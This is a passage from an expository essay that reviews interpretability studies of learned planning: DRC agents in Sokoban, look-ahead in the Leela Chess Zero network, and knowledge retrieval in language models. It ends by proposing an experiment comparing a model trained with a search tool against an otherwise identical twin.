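DRC, the network that nearly matched Thinker in Sokoban, learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no search results to imitate. It keeps a set of numbers for each square of the grid and repeatedly updates them using the numbers for nearby squares. The main version has three layers and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move.

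In the experiments by Guez and colleagues, this version solved 99% of the test levels after a billion training steps. A large network that doesn't repeat its computation solved 96%, and a simpler one solved 92%. The score alone is therefore little evidence of how DRC chooses its moves.

The team then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps before their first move. The board didn't change, so the agents gained only computing time. In a test of five networks on the same 5,000 levels, performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. An agent with a simpler memory that doesn't preserve the layout of the grid did not improve.

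DRC also worked on levels with more boxes than it was trained on. Its performance fell by 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of four, compared with 18.5% for a version with one layer and one tick. This suggests that the larger network did more than memorize its training levels, though it did not necessarily learn to search.

On the hardest levels, an external tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94%, compared with 80% for a nine-layer DRC. But the search took ten hours, while the nine-layer DRC took under 48 minutes.

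### Reading and changing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC agent on an 8×8 version of Sokoban. For each square, they used the agent's activations to try to predict whether it would later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square and which way. Each prediction had five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never.

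The probe for a square used only one layer's 32 activations at that square. It had 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban level. After training on 3,000 episodes, it predicted the agent's moves on new levels far better than a similar probe that was given the board instead of the activations. The network evidently stores information about its future moves at the squares where they will happen. But the probe was trained on the moves the agent went on to make, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network also represents routes it rejects.

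To see how plans form, Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the arrows first traced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and then a longer one that worked. In another, the agent changed which target it planned to use for a box. These examples are the best sign that the network evaluates its plans, but they don't show how often it does so.

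The team measured revision by making the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The arrows matched its later moves better as the ticks went by. This fits an iterative search, but it would also happen if the network were gradually settling on a single route.

The interventions are stronger evidence. The team built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. For each possible answer, the probe had learned a list of 32 numbers, and adding that list to a square's activations pushes the network towards that answer. The team added the list for "never" to squares along the short route and the list for a direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other they were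 for a box. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe's numbers | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random numbers | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's path, probe's numbers | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's path, random numbers | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random changes were of similar size, so disruption alone can't explain the difference. But they are a rough baseline, because their success varied widely between the five sets of random numbers. Each set of 200 levels also consisted of only 25 designs, rotated and reflected.

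The team marked only the beginning of the long route, but in the published examples, the arrows after the intervention showed the rest of it too. This suggests that the network used the altered information to form a new plan, rather than just responding to a mark that meant "move here".

The team also tested copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million training steps. Extra waiting time began to help reliably only once the probe could read the plans well. We would expect this timing if the network used these plans to search, though general improvement could also have produced both changes.

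This is the strongest evidence of internal search in any of the agents discussed so far. The plans are readable, they change over time, and changing them affects the agent's behaviour as predicted. The evidence that the agent compares routes is the least direct, and the experiments don't identify an internal score that ranks one route above another, as the definition by Hubinger and colleagues would require. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) continues this work with a more detailed account of the planning circuit in a DRC network.

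These Sokoban agents never had a search tool, so they show that internal search can arise, but not that training with a tool produces it. Even if a tool-trained agent searched internally, it might have learned to do so from ordinary practice rather than from the tool.

### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela Chess Zero network that had learned from the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network. They tested it without any external search. This makes the network closer than DRC to an agent that has lost its search tool, but they had no otherwise identical network trained without search results to compare it with.

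The team chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a much smaller network failed to solve. The best line in each puzzle has at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. Leela handles each square much as a language model handles a token, so the team could examine the activations for one square at a time.

They used a method called activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the original best move was no longer good. Then they copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original run. If the network became less likely to play the right move, those activations must have contained something it needed.

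The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 less relevant squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues also found one way this information reaches the first move. An attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares, often passed it from the square of the later move to the square of the first. In over 10% of the puzzles, cutting that link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links all at once had much less effect.

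A probe on the trained network could predict the player's next move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the higher accuracy came at least partly from what the trained network had learned.

The team uses "learned look-ahead" to mean that the network represents future moves along one line of play. They did not test whether it compares several lines, which the definition of search requires. They also chose puzzles likely to need calculation, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

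Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether Leela compares candidate moves, using 609 puzzles in which it gave about equal probability to two good first moves, A and B. Patching the square of B's follow-up move often made the network more likely to play A, and patching the square of A's follow-up often made it more likely to play B. The network's choice therefore depended partly on what would come after each move, which is close to comparing candidates.

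Cruz also found weak traces of moves up to the seventh in a line, counting both players' moves. But the mechanism depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered much more when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved than in other cases. The opponent's replies had no significant direct effect when they landed on different squares from the player's moves, even though a chess search has to take replies into account. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious.

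Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't rule out pattern recognition. If Leela had stored a sacrifice and its follow-up as one pattern, the later move would appear in its activations, and disrupting those activations would weaken its preference for the first move, even if Leela hadn't worked out either move.

### Finding the right move and playing another

Even real lookahead may not determine what a network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) measured which move Leela would have played if its processing had stopped at each layer, by skipping the later layers' contributions and passing the activations to the part of the network that selects moves.

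In one checkmate puzzle, the network's top choice went from captures in early layers to a check in layer 9, a quiet rook move in layer 12, and the correct knight sacrifice in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues describe this as a progression through increasingly complex rules of thumb, though it could look like the network trying one candidate after another. A change of move across layers is therefore weak evidence of search unless there is also evidence about where the moves lead.

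The team then collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had found the solution but the network played a different move. They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and got similar results. The square of the later move still mattered, and a probe could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. About 63% of the solutions lasted until the final processing stage.

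The final layers seem to discard these solutions because they favor safe play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When the team altered the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change added 519 solutions and lost 129.

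The team ran the search used for training on the same puzzles, and it favored the correct move over the safe one, giving the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network had found the move its search tool would have given, but its later layers discarded it.

Every one of these puzzles would count as a failure in a test without the tool. So if a model's score drops when the tool is removed, that is imperfect evidence that the model can't do what the tool did. Finding lookahead in the activations also doesn't guarantee that it controls the model's choices.

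### Paths to stored facts in language models

In chess and Sokoban, researchers know the possible moves and can compute where they lead. When a language model answers a factual question, it is less clear what options the model would search through. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) studies a related possibility, that reinforcement learning helps models find a path to facts they already store.

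One of their tests asks for the meaning of medical codes. A model may directly recall that code 57.95 is the replacement of a urinary catheter, or it may first recall the chapter of the code book, then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure. When asked to answer directly, DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 54.1%, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 77.8%. When prompted to work through the levels of the code book, DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.7% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek-V3 could evidently recall many codes step by step that it could not recall directly.

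A model that works down such a hierarchy without comparing alternatives is still recalling. Text that looks like a comparison doesn't reliably show that the model made one. The team read 40 wrong answers from a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In about 80% of them, the model used words such as "wait" but never really gave up its first guess.

A controlled experiment tested what reinforcement learning contributes. The team trained Qwen3-8B on questions about rare facts. The model had answered these questions wrongly three times, and the facts apparently did not occur in a large sample of training text. The team then tested it on common facts that it had also failed to recall. The training and test facts covered different types of relation, so the model could not reuse what it had learned about one type.

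Reinforcement learning on the rare questions raised accuracy on the common facts from 0% to 10.1%, while ordinary training on the correct answers to the same questions raised it to only 0.96%. The starting accuracy was 0% partly because the test included only questions the model had missed, and it might get a few right on another try without either kind of training. But luck probably doesn't explain most of the tenfold difference between the methods.

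Most of the gain came from sampling repeatedly during training. Accuracy reached 2.4% when the team sampled the model's answers once and trained it on the correct ones, and 9.6% when they kept sampling new answers from the latest version of the model. As in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model improved without a search tool.

Zhang and colleagues also compared activations in Qwen2.5-32B before and after further training. They used 100 questions about medical codes and 100 statements giving the answers, and measured how similar the activations were at the end of each question or statement, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. For the version trained to follow instructions, the average similarity to the original model was 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements. For the version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.808 and 0.892. They conclude that training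 changes how models process questions more than how they store facts.

That is possible, but this evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. A model prepares to reply at the end of a question, so a change in its answering style could also change the activations there. The team didn't read any candidate answers from the activations or alter the activations to see whether the answer changed. The result is compatible with better recall and gives no particular reason to infer internal search.

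### An experiment with a twin

None of these studies compares a language model's activations before and after the removal of its search tool. Studying Leela can't substitute for this comparison, because its tree search runs outside the network, so turning the search off doesn't change the activations for a given position. Removing a language model's search tool could change its activations, because it changes the text the model reads.

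A suitable experiment would use a computation-bound task, such as Sokoban levels written as text. The experimenter would train one model with a lookahead tool and an otherwise identical model without it, repeating each training run several times. The experimenter would then test both models without the tool on new levels where two pushes look equally good but one makes the level unsolvable several moves later.

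The experimenter would use the same kind of probe to try to read from each model whether each push leads to a dead end. A solving program could supply the right answers for both pushes, including the one the model rejects, which would avoid the main weakness of the Sokoban probe. Each model would need its own probe, because two models may store the same information differently. Fitting one to the shared starting model as well would show how much of this information was there before training.

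Testing the tool-trained model with its tool available would show when any search begins. If the probe can read the consequences of the two pushes when there is no tool to call, but not just before the model calls its tool, the model would appear to be doing work that it normally leaves to the tool. The twin should get both prompts too, since the tool's description alone could affect the activations.

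The decisive step would be to swap the information about the two pushes and check whether the model switches to the other push. Suppose, for illustration, that the swap changes the choice as predicted on 60% of levels for the tool-trained model and 35% for the twin, while random changes of the same size do so on 10% for both. If the difference held across training runs, it would be good evidence that training with the tool had strengthened internal search. If both models switched on 35% of levels, ordinary practice could explain the search. If the tool-trained model solved more levels but switched on only 10%, its advantage would more likely come from stored results or better rules of thumb, although the probe might also have missed the information the model used.

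The experimenter should run the probe even if the two models score equally, because later layers may override what earlier layers find, as happens in Leela. Giving both models more time to reason would add evidence of the fourth kind.

The same design is harder to apply to retrieval because the experimenter would first have to find questions for which the model represents several possible answers. For the question about the 1990 gangster film, the experimenter could look in the activations for information about each candidate film and whether it fits the clue about the director's daughter. If the model compares the films, altering that information so that only *Goodfellas* seems to fit should change its answer.
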